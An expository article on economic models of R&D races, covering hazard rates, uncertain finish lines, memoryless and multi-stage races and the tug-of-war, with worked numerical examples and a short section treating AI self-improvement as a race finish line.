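# R&amp;D race models with chance discovery and an unknown finish line

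## What a race model contains

In an R&D race, competitors spend on research and development to be first to a discovery, and the winner takes most or all of the prize, which is often a patent. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives two examples. In 1998 Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be first to sequence the human genome. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but Celera, initially the underdog, finished a draft in 2000 and, by Doraszelski's account, won. In 2000 the chip designer Transmeta unveiled an Intel-compatible processor that used very little power. Intel promised to match it by the middle of 2001 and to retake the lead a year or two later.

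Researchers use R&D race models to study whether competitors work harder or ease off as the prize seems nearer, and what they do when they cannot tell how near it is. A team sequencing a genome can count the bases it has left to read, but a team looking for a new kind of drug may not know whether it is a month or twenty years from success until it succeeds.

### Prize, effort, cost and rivals

*Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a single firm with no rival, and this model already contains most of the parts of a race model. The firm must cover some distance to win a prize worth a fixed sum, and partial progress earns nothing. Effort, the rate at which the firm spends on research, has diminishing returns, so going twice as fast takes more than twice the effort. The firm also discounts the future, so a dollar received or paid next year counts for less than a dollar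 today.

When the firm knows the distance, discounting is the only reason effort rises. A firm that spent the same amount every year could shift some early spending to later, finish on the same day, and pay less in today's money. Diminishing returns stop it from leaving everything to the end. Without discounting, effort would stay level.

Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5% a year, the distance is 20 units, and the yearly cost is half the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. Under Grossman and Shapiro's conditions, the firm then spends about 2.3 a year at the start and 5 a year at the end, and finishes after 7.6 years. At every moment the firm spends 5% of what the project is currently worth to it, which is about 47 at the start and 100 at the finish. That exact proportion comes from the choice of cost curve, but in their model any firm that discounts spends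 more when the project is worth more.

Rivals add two more parts to the model. The first is what each firm can observe. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) separates technological uncertainty (how much work the project needs) from market uncertainty (when a rival might finish). Its firm holds a belief about when the rival will finish, but the rival never responds to what the firm does. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982), every firm chooses a plan and knows the others' payoffs and odds, but not their research findings. In Doraszelski's model, firms adjust their effort to how much research each side has accumulated.

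The other part is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no competitor can gain by changing only its own. A strategy is a rule for how much to spend in each situation. The competitors may all prefer a slower race than the equilibrium produces, even though none of them would stick to the slower one.

Grossman and Shapiro did not know whether rivalry would strengthen the tendency of effort to rise during a race. A firm that falls behind might work harder, which would raise effort as the race goes on. Or one firm's early progress might make its rival slow down or give up, in which case firms would work hardest at the beginning, while either could still take the lead. Much of the later literature is an attempt to settle this question.

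### Hazard rates

These models represent luck with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For example, at the death rates of 2023, according to the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, a man who has reached 80 has a 5.6% chance of dying within a year, and a man who has reached 95 has a 26% chance. Each of these rates counts only men who have lived to that age. Out of 100,000 boys born, more die at 80 (2,825) than at 95 (1,661), because only 6,333 live to be 95.

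For a research project, the event is the discovery, and "still alive" means still unsolved. The discovery hazard is the chance per year, or per month, of making the discovery now, given that it has not been made so far.

### From distance to chance of success

Suppose a competitor does not know where the finish line lies, the finish line being the amount of accumulated progress that wins the prize. Write z for progress so far, F(z) for the probability that the line lies at z or before it, and f(z) for the density of that probability at z. The probability that the line lies within the next small step dz is f(z) times dz. But a competitor who has reached z without success has ruled out all the ground up to z, and so has to divide by the probability that remains, 1 − F(z). The chance of success per further unit of progress is therefore

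h(z) = f(z) / (1 − F(z))

Kamien and Schwartz use this formula, and so do Grossman and Shapiro. It gives the chance of discovery per unit covered, and multiplying that chance by the team's speed gives the discovery hazard. A team that covers two units a year, with a 5% chance per unit, has a discovery hazard of 10% a year.

One can also recover F from the chances at each point. Grossman and Shapiro infer from this that, for a single competitor, a model of chance discovery is mathematically the same as one in which effort carries the firm towards a finish line it cannot see, provided the chance of a breakthrough equals a term for current effort multiplied by a term for past progress.

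The table applies the formula to four beliefs about where the finish line is, each with an average distance of 20 units. Each entry is the chance of success per further unit for a competitor who has not yet succeeded.

| Belief about the finish line | At the start | After 10 units | After 20 units | After 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: exactly 20 units away | 0 | 0 | certain | race over |
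| Uniform: anywhere from 0 to 40, all equally likely | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |
| Exponential with mean 20 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mixture: even odds of an exponential with mean 5 or with mean 35 | 11.4% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Under a uniform belief about where the finish line is, work that fails to reach it rules out some positions, so the chance of discovery per unit of further work rises. Under an exponential belief, failure leaves that chance unchanged. Reinganum's race model uses this memoryless case, in which the discovery hazard depends on current effort and not on past work.

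The mixture describes a problem that is either easy or hard, but nobody knows which. Either kind alone would be memoryless, but under the mixture, 20 units of work without success raise the probability that the problem is hard from one half to 97%, and the expected distance still to go rises from 20 units to 34. So a team can make steady progress and still have good reason to think the prize is further off than when it started. Under the uniform belief, the same 20 units of work cut the expected remaining distance to 10. Whether a prize "seems nearer" therefore depends on both what the competitor first believed and how far it has come.

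Effort follows these shapes fairly closely, at least for Grossman and Shapiro's single firm. If the chance per unit never falls and the finish line must lie within some known limit, effort rises, and a firm that starts the project never abandons it. If the chance is constant, effort is too. If the chance falls only briefly or mildly, effort may keep rising. Otherwise effort may drop, or the firm may quit when the chance per unit multiplied by the prize no longer covers the lowest cost of a unit of progress. With a prize of 100 and the mixture in the table, a firm that cannot buy a unit of progress for less than 3.4 would give up after 20 units. Kamien and Schwartz had also found rising expenditure, but they assumed a chance that never falls and warned that growing pessimism about the project's feasibility could undo the result.

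A firm can suddenly learn where the finish line is. Suppose the prize lies at either 10 or 30 units, with even odds, and the costs and discount rate are the same as in the earlier example. Spending climbs to about 3.7 a year as the firm approaches 10 units. If it finds nothing there, spending drops immediately to 2.3, then climbs again towards 5. Grossman and Shapiro call this drop a "disappointment effect".

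The project is worth more to this firm when the distance is uncertain. On the same numbers, it is worth about 54 at the start if the distance to the finish line is exponentially distributed with mean 20, against 47 if the distance is known to be exactly 20. The firm gains more from a line that is closer than average than it loses from one that is farther by the same amount. With the uncertain line, spending stays at 2.7 a year, which is above the known-distance path for the first three units and below it afterwards. Grossman and Shapiro prove that a risk-neutral firm always prefers an uncertain distance to a certain one with the same average. They also show that adding more uncertainty to an already uncertain distance can hurt the firm, because it can delay bad news that would have saved it money.

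### Common and independent targets

A model with more than one competitor must also specify whether they share a finish line. A common target lies at the same unknown distance for every competitor. With independent targets, each competitor's distance is drawn separately, so one may need less work than another. Reinganum's firms all face the same odds, but their targets are independent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a common target, although reaching it brings a disaster instead of a prize. Two firms advance a technology, and it is as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses a single unknown threshold. Whether it strikes depends only on the leader's position.

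The choice between independent and common targets changes the odds considerably. Under the uniform belief from the table, a follower that has reached 10 units without success has a 3.3% chance of succeeding on its next unit of progress if the targets are independent. If the target is common and the leader has reached 20 units without success, the follower has no chance until it passes the leader, because the target can't lie in the range the leader has already covered. Extra competitors also speed up discovery less when the target is common. If two equally fast firms have independent exponential targets averaging 20 units, the first success comes after each has progressed 10 units, on average. If they share one such target, it comes after 20 units on average, the same as for one firm alone.

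When firms share a common target, a rival's failure also tells them something about where that target is. A follower who sees that the leader has reached 20 without a discovery learns that the target is beyond 20. If the targets were independent and the odds known, the follower would learn nothing about its own prospects. Real races probably fall somewhere in between. Two laboratories seeking a drug for the same disease face the same biology but may be testing quite different compounds.

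### Runaway self-improvement as a finish line

Runaway self-improvement is AI progress that accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called it an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. In this account, progress accelerates only if the workforce's growth outpaces the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

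The start of self-improvement looks like the finish line of a race because the leader's advantage may grow from there. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) argues that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Nobody knows where the finish line is. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not reached it and that newer systems are probably approaching it, but they consider several factors poorly measured: how quickly research gets harder, how much computing power experiments need, whether training data will run short, and which tasks will resist automation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the line as the point at which a small improvement in AI begins to cause further improvement larger than itself. That point need not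 coincide with any particular level of capability, so better capability tests would not settle where it is. A developer could cross it before any acceleration became visible, or use money and computing power to progress very fast without crossing it. The standard race model fits this situation poorly because it assumes that everyone can tell when somebody has won.

There may also be no finish line. Ord allows that self-improvement might only speed progress up by some multiple, or fizzle out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided on whether recursive improvement is possible at all, as well as on its timing and risks. Kamien and Schwartz assumed that enough effort always completes the project. If there is instead a one-in-five probability that no line exists, and otherwise the exponential with mean 20 still applies,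 the chance of reaching the line per unit is no longer a constant 5%. It starts at 4% and falls to 3% after 20 units without success and 1.8% after 40. By then, the probability that there is no line has risen from 20% to 65%.

It is also unclear whether AI developers share a common target. The underlying difficulty of AI research is presumably much the same for all of them, which suggests a common finish line, but their methods, data and computing power differ. According to Burtsev, when improvements spread between organisations, the group can become self-amplifying even if no member would be on its own. One developer's progress then brings the finish line closer for the others, an effect that neither a common target nor independent targets can represent.

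## The memoryless race

In the early models of R&D races, a firm's discovery hazard depended on its current spending, not on its earlier work. Economists built these models to find out whether more competition speeds up invention, and they could study that without tracking which firm was ahead.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) considers identical firms that each decide once, at the start, how much to invest. A firm's investment determines its discovery hazard, which stays fixed until one firm succeeds and takes the whole prize. Because the firms' luck is independent, their hazards add up. Suppose a firm has a hazard of 0.6 a year and its only rival has 0.2. The combined hazard is 0.8, so the race lasts 1.25 years on average, and the firm wins three times out of four.

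Loury concluded that each firm invests less when it faces more rivals. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption and reached the opposite conclusion. Loury's firms pay for all their research up front, whereas Lee and Wilde's pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone makes the discovery.

### Up-front and running costs

Write P for the prize, r for the discount rate, h for the firm's own discovery hazard, a for the combined hazard of all its rivals, and x for what the firm spends. Being in the race is worth

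Loury: Ph / (a + h + r) − x

Lee and Wilde: (Ph − x) / (a + h + r)

In Loury's formula x is a single payment, and in Lee and Wilde's it is a yearly rate. (Lee and Wilde also allow a fixed entry fee, which has no effect on how hard a firm works once it has entered.)

An extra rival raises a, which makes the firm less likely to win. If the firm pays for research up front, for example by building a plant for one project, its cost stays the same and it can't recover the money when a rival patents first, so research becomes a worse investment. If the firm pays as it goes, for example by employing scientists by the month, the extra rival also lowers its expected cost, because the race tends to end sooner and the firm can then stop paying.

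A lower cost explains why effort need not fall, but effort rises because a rival makes waiting less attractive. A firm that fails this year can try again next year if it has no rivals, but a rival may have won by then.

### A race solved step by step

Take a prize of 1, a discount rate of 0.1 a year and a running cost of h²/2 a year, so that doubling the hazard quadruples the cost. The hazard h can then serve as the measure of effort. Being in the race is worth

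V = (h − h²/2) / (0.1 + a + h)

The firm chooses the h that makes V as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − h)(0.1 + a + h) = h − h²/2, and dividing both sides by (0.1 + a + h) gives

h = 1 − V

A firm's effort equals the prize minus the value of being in the race. A discovery wins the prize but ends the race, so the firm gains the difference. Doraszelski's model, in which past research can raise the chance of discovery, gives the same rule when past research has no effect.

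To get numbers, multiply out the condition above and simplify it to

(0.1 + a)(1 − h) = h²/2

For a firm with no rivals, a is zero, and the solution is h = 0.36. The project is worth 0.64 to this firm, so a discovery today would add only 0.36.

Now a second firm enters. If it also works at 0.36, the first firm's best reply is 0.60. The newcomer's best reply to 0.60 is 0.68, the first firm's reply to that is 0.69, and the two settle at an equilibrium of 0.70, where each firm's effort is the best reply to the other's. As a check, 0.796 × 0.304 and 0.696²/2 both come to 0.242. With five firms, a is 4h, and each firm works at 0.89.

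The table also shows results for Loury's version, with the same prize and discount rate, but with each firm paying h²/2 once at the start. The important comparison between the two effort columns is how each changes as firms join, not their levels, because one cost is a total and the other a yearly rate.

| Number of firms | Running cost: effort of each | Running cost: value of the race to each | Running cost: average wait | Up-front cost: effort of each | Up-front cost: average wait |
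|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 years | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 years | 0.50 | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.22 years | 0.39 | 0.51 years |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.11 years | 0.30 | 0.34 years |

With an up-front cost, each firm's effort rises when a second firm enters and falls as more join, which is consistent with Loury's analysis. Added competition raises a firm's effort as long as the firm's own hazard exceeds its rivals' combined hazard plus the discount rate. This can hold for a firm alone, but never when there are two or more identical firms. Under either kind of cost, discovery comes sooner with more firms, because the extra firms more than offset any drop in each firm's effort.

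Reinganum thought the running cost was more realistic, since a firm can and would stop work when a rival gets the patent. Real projects usually have both kinds of cost, so the effect of an extra rival depends on what share of the money a firm has to commit before it knows whether it will win. Gan (2026) takes up the same question for AI in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and finds that more labs make each one race harder if the industry's disaster hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. If it does, each lab may devote less to research.

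When firms commit their money up front, the order in which they commit also matters. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, studied contests in which each player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. Loury's race is such a contest when firms do not discount. Early players put in more effort to discourage later players, who can see it. The later players cut back by less than the early ones add, so five players who move one after another put in more total effort than 24 who move at once.

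### What the losers get, and what the race costs

These results all assume that losers get nothing. Reinganum also considers imitation, where a loser can copy the discovery and collect a reward. In the running-cost example, if the loser of a two-firm race gets half the prize, each firm's effort falls from 0.70 to 0.42. If every firm collects the full prize whoever makes the discovery, each firm's effort falls as rivals are added, from 0.36 for a firm alone to 0.23 with two firms and 0.14 with five. Effort still doesn't fall to zero, because no firm can count on a rival to succeed. Lee and Wilde's answer therefore requires both a running cost and a prize that goes mostly to the winner.

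Racing is also expensive for the firms. If the two firms in the example chose their efforts jointly to maximize their combined value, each would work at 0.27 instead of 0.70. The discovery would take 1.9 years on average instead of 0.72, but the race would be worth 0.73 to the pair instead of 0.61. Average spending before the discovery is 18% of the prize with one firm, 35% with two and 45% with five.

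Firms overspend in Lee and Wilde's model, as they do in Loury's, where the cost is paid up front. *Distributional Competition* (2026), which studies a more general model where firms choose the whole probability distribution of their discovery dates, explains why. A firm counts the full prize as its gain from winning, while someone choosing for everyone would count only the benefit of getting the discovery sooner than the firm's rivals would have made it. This comparison treats the prize as the whole benefit of the discovery. If a new drug is worth much more to patients than its patent is worth to the company, the faster race may be better for society even though it is worse for the firms.

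Entry makes the overspending worse. In the example, a tenth firm still expects to gain 0.05 by joining, and an eleventh would also expect a gain, so firms would keep joining without limit. Loury shows that entry stops if very small research programmes are inefficient, but only after too many firms have joined.

### Constant hazard as an unknown finish line

Nothing so far has mentioned distance. Reinganum's version does: each firm accumulates knowledge and succeeds when it has enough, but nobody knows how much is enough. The probability that z units or fewer will do is

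F(z) = 1 − e^(−λz)

which is the exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/λ.

An exponentially distributed finish line is equivalent to a discovery hazard that depends only on current effort. The probability that a firm reaches z units of knowledge without success is e^(−λz), and the density of the finish line at z is λe^(−λz). The chance of discovery per unit of knowledge is the density divided by that probability, which equals λ for every z. A firm that gathers u units a year therefore has a discovery hazard of λu.

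Conversely, a firm whose discovery hazard is always λu has a probability e^(−λz) of gathering z units without making the discovery, however fast or slowly it gathers them. Its chances are the same as those of a firm moving towards a finish line that it cannot see and whose distance is exponentially distributed. In the worked example λ is 1, so the line is 1 unit away on average, and each of the two firms covers 0.70 units a year. A firm that has covered three units without success is still 1 unit away on average.

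Reinganum calls the exponential distribution an extremely "diffuse" belief because, however much a firm has learned without success, the next bit of knowledge is equally likely to succeed. But a firm with this belief is certain that the finish line exists and knows the average distance to it. It also thinks near positions are more likely than far ones. If λ is 1, there is a 63% chance that the line lies within the first unit and a 5% chance that it lies beyond the third. If the firm were unsure of λ, its hazard would fall as it kept failing, as with the earlier mixture of easy and hard problems.

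The memoryless race is therefore already a race towards an unknown finish line, with independent targets. Because the targets are independent, the hazards can be added together.

### No leader

In Reinganum's model, firms can base their spending on how much knowledge each has gathered, but in equilibrium each firm's effort depends only on the date. A firm with ten years of research behind it is no more likely to make the discovery next month than a firm that has just started and spends the same amount, so neither has a lead to protect or a gap to close. Reinganum warned that this result would not carry over to other distributions.

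The firms also learn nothing from failure, whether their own or a rival's. The two firms in the example work at 0.70 on the first day and, if neither has succeeded, are still working at that level three years later.

This model can't show whether effort rises or falls as the prize seems nearer, because firms go from no discovery to a discovery with no stage in between at which they are close.

### Why effort can still rise over time

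In Reinganum's own version, effort does rise from start to finish, for two reasons that have nothing to do with progress.

One is a deadline, a fixed date on which the race ends whether or not anyone has succeeded. Reinganum calls it "Doomsday". Effort equals the prize minus the value of being in the race. As the deadline approaches, less of the race remains, so that value falls to zero and effort rises towards the full prize. If the two-firm example had a deadline, each firm would work at 0.70 three years before it, 0.77 one year before, 0.84 six months before and 1.00 at the end. A later deadline lowers effort on every date before the original one, although each firm then plans to gather more knowledge in total.

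Reinganum also interprets the deadline as the date when firms conclude that the invention is impossible and give up. This fits badly with the model's exponential belief, under which no amount of failure is evidence that the invention is impossible. Firms would therefore have no reason to change their minds on any date. The deadline makes more sense as something imposed from outside, such as the end of a funding programme.

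The other reason is that Reinganum assumes the prize has the same present value whenever a firm wins it, so its value at the time of winning grows at the discount rate. This makes effort grow at the same rate, even without a deadline. With the numbers from the two-firm example, effort would begin at 0.67, reach 0.81 after two years and pass 1 shortly after four. A fast-growing market could have this effect on real firms.

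Rising spending is therefore poor evidence that competitors are getting closer to a discovery, or even that they think they are. In Reinganum's model, firms' budgets and discovery hazards rise together, while the expected distance to the finish line stays the same.

### The objection that research accumulates

Most research builds on earlier research. A team that has spent five years on a problem usually has data, equipment and half-working methods that a new team lacks. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that the memoryless contest is not really a race, since no firm can pull ahead. This is also why the model predicts vigorous competition until the discovery, because a firm that could fall behind might give up. Doraszelski adds that these models assume knowledge has no value, so they cannot be used to test whether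 it affects behaviour.

Some searches are nearly memoryless. A company that tests compounds in random order from a library of millions, with a known rate of hits, has about the same chance on its next test as on its first. It can spend more to test faster, but its failed tests give it almost no advantage over a rival starting on a different library. For most other projects, the objection is right that a firm's past work should affect what it does next.

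The model is still useful because it separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of being ahead or behind. In a real industry, a firm that speeds up when a competitor appears may be reacting to the threat of losing the prize, to having fallen behind, or to the news that the problem is solvable. The memoryless race leaves out the last two, so rivalry alone explains why effort nearly doubles, from 0.36 to 0.70, when one rival enters. The model doesn't show how much of this increase would remain in a race with leaders and followers, where a follower that expects to lose has less reason to try.

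Later models made a firm's position in the race matter again but kept the simple mathematics. Hammond (2022) explains in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* that the economists Harris and Vickers treated Lee and Wilde's race as a single step in a longer contest. Within each step, a firm's past work doesn't affect its chance of making a discovery, but winning the step moves the firm closer to the prize.

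## Multi-stage races and the tug-of-war

Once research accumulates, one firm can be ahead of another, and the follower has to decide whether to keep going. In the simplest race of this kind, each firm knows how far both are from the finish line, and a firm that pays for a unit of progress always gets it. The slightest lead can then make the follower quit at once.

### A known finish line and no luck

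*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) analyses a race of this kind, using a model Vickers developed with the economist Christopher Harris. Two firms take turns choosing how far to advance, and the first to reach the finish line takes the prize. Neither recovers what it has spent.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each firm, advancing k units in one turn costs k², and neither firm discounts the future. Units are indivisible, so a firm with no rival would advance one unit per turn and pay 1 each time.

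We can solve this race by working backwards from the finish. A firm 3 units away can finish in one turn for 9, which is worth paying for a prize of 10. A firm 4 units away would have to pay 16 to finish in one turn, which is too much. So if the leader is 3 units away and the follower is 4 or more, the follower can't win, because the leader would finish as soon as the follower got close. The follower therefore spends nothing more, and the leader covers the last 3 units at the cheap pace.

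Getting within 3 units first is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7. A firm 5 units away will pay 4 to jump there in one turn, but a firm 6 units away would have to pay 9, so it won't. So a firm at 5 beats a firm at 6, whoever moves first. The same reasoning gives further thresholds at 7, 8, 9 and 10 units. If a threshold lies between the two firms, the follower gives up. If both firms are between the same two thresholds, whichever moves first jumps to the one nearer the finish and the other quits.

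When firms can move more often, the thresholds get closer together. Vickers shows that, in the limit of ever more frequent moves and under fairly mild conditions on costs, almost any lead decides the race. The winner then behaves as if it had no rival, except perhaps on its first move. If it discounts the future, its effort rises as it nears the finish, for the same reason a lone firm's does.

A "lead" in this model also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. For example, if cost rises with the square of speed and both firms discount equally, a firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish line and still make the rival quit.

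Vickers and Harris also studied the case of a common target, where firms can see the gap between them but not the distance to the finish. They showed that an equilibrium exists but could not describe it. Vickers turned instead to races made of separate steps, where luck determines how long each step takes.

### How a follower can overtake

The chance of a lucky win is not enough to keep a follower in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues study two firms whose discovery hazards rise with the time they have spent on research. Neither can speed up, so the firm that started later always has the lower hazard, although it could still win. Research would be profitable for one firm alone, but not for two that both continued until the discovery.

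Here too a tiny head start makes the follower drop out immediately, which the paper calls "ε-preemption". If both firms carried on, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against an active rival. It would then stay whatever the follower did, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything beforehand. The argument fails if the prize is large enough to support two firms, because then neither has to leave.

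A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can become the favourite. This can happen when the race has discrete steps, such as a preliminary invention that a firm must make before it can develop a patentable design. A follower that gets lucky and makes the preliminary invention first takes the lead, and its rival may then quit. Fudenberg and colleagues find that both firms may compete for the first step even when the whole race could not support two firms.

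Delayed observation also lets a follower catch up. In another of their models, each firm advances by zero, one or two units per period and sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Suppose the prize is 10, advancing one unit costs 1 and advancing two costs 3. The leader needs one more unit to finish and the follower needs two. If both firms finish in the same period with equal progress, each wins half the time.

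In equilibrium, both firms randomize. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would pay 3 to draw level and win half the time. If the leader always went fast, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money. The leader therefore goes slowly with probability 0.6, which makes the follower's expected gain from a sprint (0.6 × 5) equal to the sprint's cost of 3. The follower quits with probability 0.6 and sprints otherwise, so it draws level 24% of the time and wins 12% of the time.

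A follower two or more units behind quits even when observation is delayed. As the delay shrinks, followers have less opportunity to catch up, and in the limit only firms that are exactly level compete.

### The tug-of-war

In these models a follower is mostly either in the race or out of it. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) let competitors adjust their effort during the race, and who advances next depends on chance. Their main model is a tug-of-war, in which only the gap between competitors matters and a large enough lead wins. They found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes.

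Vickers had already solved a version of the tug-of-war exactly. In this version, each advance is a memoryless race, the running cost is half the square of effort, and there is no discounting. A competitor's effort equals the amount by which the value of its position would rise if it made the next advance. The table shows the solution for a prize of 1 and a winning lead of four.

| Gap | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader makes the next advance | Leader wins the race |
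|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.31 | 0.31 | 50% | 50% |
| One | 0.31 | 0.15 | 67% | 80% |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.04 | 80% | 96% |
| Three | 0.04 | 0.005 | 89% | 99.5% |

The first advance halves the follower's effort and leaves the leader's unchanged. After that, both efforts fall quickly as the prize gets nearer, though the leader's falls more slowly. By the time the leader needs only one more advance, it is working at about an eighth of its original rate.

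The leader slows down because the follower is its only reason to hurry. Without discounting, it would work as slowly as it could if it had no rival, since it would lose nothing by waiting and slower research costs less.

Rasmusen (1989), in the unpublished paper *A Theory of Rivalry*, offers an explanation for why the leader works harder than the follower. Competition is most intense when the rivals are level, so that is when they spend the most. A follower that catches up gains a better position but must then spend heavily to compete with a level rival. A leader that stays ahead avoids that spending, so it gains more from winning the next round. The result does not require a particular formula for luck, but the rivals must be alike in everything except position. It does not hold in the last round, where both make the same effort because there is no later stage to spend on.

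The pattern also holds when luck is modeled differently. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, assume that a player's chance of winning each battle equals its share of the total effort. In their model, both players keep trying until the end, the leader tries harder, and their combined effort falls as either gets closer to winning.

### A two-step race solved backwards

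In a multi-stage race, the first competitor to complete a fixed number of steps wins. This describes most R&D better than a tug-of-war does, because most patents go to the first firm to finish, whatever its lead. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) study a race with two firms and two steps. They find that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up.

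The memoryless race solved earlier, with a prize of 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a running cost of h²/2, can serve as one step of such a race. Write V(m, n) for the value of the race to a firm with m steps left when its rival has n. Write h for the firm's own effort and g for its rival's. Then

V(m, n) = [h × V(m − 1, n) + g × V(m, n − 1) − h²/2] / (0.1 + h + g)

The first term in the brackets is what the firm gets if it completes the next step first, and the second is what it gets if its rival does. A firm that has finished has a value of 1, and a firm whose rival has finished has a value of 0. The best effort is the gain from completing a step:

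h = V(m − 1, n) − V(m, n)

**Level, one step left.** This is the two-firm memoryless race again. Each firm works at 0.696, and the race is worth 0.304 to each.

**One step left against two.** If the leader completes a step, it wins 1. If the follower does, the firms are level with one step left, which is worth 0.304 to each. The leader's effort is h and the follower's is g, so

Leader: V(1, 2) = (h + 0.304g − h²/2) / (0.1 + h + g), with h = 1 − V(1, 2)

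Follower: V(2, 1) = (0.304g − g²/2) / (0.1 + h + g), with g = 0.304 − V(2, 1)

The solution is h = 0.469 and g = 0.249. Substituting these efforts into the value equations gives the leader a value of 0.435/0.818 = 0.531 and the follower a value of 0.045/0.818 = 0.055. These values give back the same efforts, since 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 and 0.304 − 0.055 = 0.249.

**Level, two steps left.** The firm that completes a step first moves to a position worth 0.531, and the other to one worth 0.055. Both firms make the same effort, so

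V(2, 2) = (0.531h + 0.055h − h²/2) / (0.1 + 2h), with h = 0.531 − V(2, 2)

This gives an effort of 0.35 and a value of 0.18.

Both firms therefore start at 0.35 and, because the steps are memoryless, stay there until one of them completes a step. That firm then speeds up to 0.47 and the other slows to 0.25, which gives the leader a 65% chance of completing the next step and winning. If the follower completes the next step instead, both speed up to 0.70 and have equal chances of winning. The firm that completes the first step wins 83% of the time.

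A lone firm with the same costs would work at 0.27 with two steps left and at 0.36 with one, an increase of about a third. Two firms that stay level double their effort over the same step. The leader also speeds up by about a third, but it works much less hard than it would if its rival were also one step from the prize. Each firm works less hard when one is ahead than it would at the same distance from the finish if the two were level.

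The follower slows down because completing a step would only bring it level with the leader, in a costly contest worth 0.30 to it. At the start, completing a step would have gained it 0.35. The leader's next step would bring it 1, but its current position is already worth 0.53, partly because the follower has slowed down, so the step would gain it 0.47.

### Longer races

Vickers solved a three-step race without discounting. The next table compares those results with results for the same race at a discount rate of 0.1. The prize is again 1 and the running cost is h²/2.

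| Steps left (leader, follower) | With discounting: leader | With discounting: follower | No discounting: leader | No discounting: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2, 3 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1, 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2, 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With either discount rate, a firm with a given number of steps left works hardest when its rival has the same number. Discounting matters most when one firm is far ahead. Without it, a leader that extends its lead from one step to two cuts its effort from 0.31 to 0.17, although it is now closer to the prize. With discounting, the same leader speeds up slightly, from 0.32 to 0.37. In both cases the follower barely matters by then, and the leader is approaching the pace of a lone firm, which is nearly zero without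 discounting and 0.36 with a discount rate of 10% a year.

So a leader's spending near the finish may rise or fall, depending on how much it would lose from delay even without a rival. In these examples, the follower cuts its effort each time the leader pulls further ahead.

These examples assume identical firms, a particular cost curve and memoryless steps, meaning that past work on a step doesn't affect the chance of completing it. Harris and Vickers claim their results for the multi-stage race only "under certain conditions", but state their tug-of-war results without that qualification. If past work instead makes a step easier to complete, a follower may have reason to work harder than the leader. An early laboratory test, also called *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), gave the theory only limited support.

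### When the higher spender always wins

The follower in the two-step race keeps trying partly because it might get lucky. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, remove that luck by making each step an all-pay auction, in which the competitor that spends more wins for certain and both lose what they spent. Competitors vary their spending at random, because a rival could easily outbid a predictable amount.

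If the only prize comes at the end and both competitors value it equally, they exert effort only when they are level. Whoever wins the first step from a level start wins all the others without further effort. This resembles the immediate dropout in the race without luck. Karagözoğlu and colleagues describe the same pattern in the all-pay version of the tug-of-war, where all the effort goes into the first battle.

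The result changes if each step carries a prize of its own. In R&D this could be a technique that also cuts costs elsewhere in the business. Konrad and Kovenock show that every step is then worth fighting for, and even a large lead does not fully discourage the follower. For a final prize of 1 and a step prize of 0.1, their formulas give:

| Gap | Expected total spending on the next step | Follower's chance of winning the next step |
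|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.10 | 50% (each) |
| One step | 0.05 | 5% |
| Two or more steps | 0.10 | 50% |

A follower far behind wins the next step as often as the leader does. One more step doesn't change what either expects from the final prize, so they compete for the 0.1 on equal terms. When the follower is only one step behind, the leader could lose its advantage for the final prize and competes hard to keep it, so the follower rarely catches up.

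The follower's persistence therefore does not mean it is likely to win the race. When it has two steps left and the leader has one, it wins the final prize about 2% of the time with these numbers, compared with 17% in the two-step race solved above. If the step prize were as large as the final prize, the follower's chance of winning the next step would rise from 5% to 25%.

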